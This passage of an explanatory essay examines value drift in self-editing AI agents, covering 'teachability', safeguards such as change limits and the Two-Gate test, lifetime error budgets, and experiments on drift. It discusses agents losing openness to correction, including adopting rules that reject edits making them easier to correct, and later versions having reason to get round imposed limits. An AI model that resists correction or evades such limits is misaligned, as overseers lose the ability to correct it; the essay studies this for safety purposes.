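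An agent can also lose the guarantee by shrinking its memory. The paper proves that a learner whose memory has a fixed number of states cannot reliably learn rules like the house-number ones, even though those rules have a VC dimension of 1. With enough examples, two logs that require different rules will leave the learner's memory in the same state.

### Whether the agent stays teachable

In June 2026 the same researchers extended the idea to an agent's openness to correction in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They divide a self-editing agent into five parts: what it can represent, how it updates, which edits it accepts, its memory, and what it treats as utility. The 2025 paper also listed five parts, but it had architecture and the hardware or software the agent runs on instead of memory and utility.

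An agent is called *teachable* if it can still take in new information from people, including corrections, after any series of edits that its controls permit. An agent could stop being teachable without resisting anyone. It might discard a concept that a correction depends on, or gradually give corrections less weight than task rewards. It might also adopt a rule that rejects any edit that would make it easier to correct.

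The theorem about G is proved, but the 2026 paper is a position paper that argues for its claims about teachability without proving them. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that agents will have an incentive to become less teachable because corrections can reduce their expected utility. This is less clear for an agent whose utility function rewards accepting corrections.

A small experiment illustrates the idea by comparing two copies of a classifier, one that stopped training at a fixed limit and one that continued. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. After the same corrective training, the copy that had trained for longer improved by 0.0044 on new cases and the other by 0.0050. This is weak evidence, because the variation between runs was several times larger than the difference and neither classifier edited itself.

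### Which of these outcomes change the agent's preferences?

Suppose the delivery agent tries to shorten its goal line and accidentally drops the words "from their address", so that anybody's signature now counts. This is a preference change, because the agent now ranks outcomes differently. Gandhi's preferences change too, but he knows what each pill does and is mistaken only about where the series will end.

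An ε-optimizer may keep its goal but pursue it badly. If the agent's goal line and its reading of that line are unchanged, it still prefers a signed parcel to an unsigned one, so its decline in performance is not a change in preferences. Its effective objective may still have changed, because an agent that parks forever no longer works towards signatures. An observer couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had a bad planner or a new goal, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

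An agent that keeps its goal but can no longer learn from corrections usually has the same preferences as before, but any mistake in the goal becomes permanent. Its preferences do change if its goal is a rule for learning what the manager wants and it edits that rule so that her complaints no longer count, because it then ranks whole histories differently.

### Safeguards and their costs

A limit on total change would stop drift like Gandhi's. The manager could keep a copy of the original constraint at the depot and let the agent weaken its own version to no less than 95 per cent of the original, however many edits it makes. Later versions of the agent would have a reason to get round the limit, so someone else has to enforce it. Alexander's Gandhi gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. But the limit also blocks changes that the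 original agent would have welcomed if it had known more.

Making the agent more patient slows the growth of an ε-optimizer's losses but makes false beliefs more dangerous. For an ε-ignorant agent with ε = 0.01, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on the loss from 17 per cent of the maximum to nearly 100 per cent.

To preserve an agent's ability to learn, Wang and colleagues propose a *Two-Gate* test. An edit passes only if it clearly reduces errors on cases set aside for testing and keeps the new rules within a fixed family of limited flexibility. If those cases measure error rates to within 0.03 and each edit must bring a real improvement of at least 0.02, the measured improvement must be at least 0.08. The test would then usually reject an edit that truly cut the error rate from 0.30 to 0.25. The test also requires a trustworthy measure of flexibility, and the agent must not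 be able to weaken the test. Even if these requirements are met, the test checks only the agent's predictions, not its goal.

A long series of tests will eventually let a bad edit through. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a useless edit, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 is 64 per cent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests that share one error budget for the agent's whole life. If that budget were 5 per cent and each test used half of what remained, the twentieth test could allow an error only once in about 21 million cases. The agent would then need far more evidence and would miss more real improvements. Other schedules are less severe, but they still leave less of the budget for later tests.

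A test can also reward the wrong thing every time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can pass every test while getting steadily worse. Suppose the delivery agent serves ten addresses and the test counts deliveries made within an hour. At first the agent reaches all ten, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each edit speeds up delivery to one address and ends delivery to another. After five edits, the agent scores 5 but serves only five addresses. Nobody has changed its goal or tried to cheat. An occasional longer test would reveal the loss, but it would take more time and computing.

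Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any test that always finishes, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. A strict time limit rules out this construction but leaves the gap that the ten addresses illustrate.

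To keep an agent teachable, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving part of its capacity for corrections. The agent can't use that part to increase its reward, so it will perform somewhat worse in the short term.

### How to measure drift

To detect drift, a researcher could save a copy of the original agent and let another copy edit itself. At intervals, the researcher would put both in the same situations and use the original utility function to score their behavior over a long period, with little or no discounting. If the self-editing copy's loss kept growing with the number of edits while the saved copy's stayed level, that would be good evidence that errors accumulate. To identify the kind of error, the researcher could ask both copies to rank the same fully described outcomes, then give both the same correction and check whether it carried over to new cases.

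Existing experiments only partly test whether small errors add up over many edits. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them revise those values in each round. The range of average final scores was three times as wide with fixed values as with revisable ones. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. Coding scores don't measure whether the agents also came to prefer different outcomes.

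*Layered Mutability* (2026) tested whether undoing an edit restores the original behaviour. The experiment changed two sentences in the self-descriptions of two language models, let each model accumulate 50 memory entries, and then restored the original sentences. By a letter-by-letter measure, the models' answers were still about 98 per cent as far from the originals as after the edit alone. The memories may have preserved the edit's effect, but the edit alone had already made the answers about three-quarters different, which left little room to measure any further change. Comparing these models with unedited models that had unrelated memories would help to separate the edit's lasting effect from the ordinary effect of having more memories.
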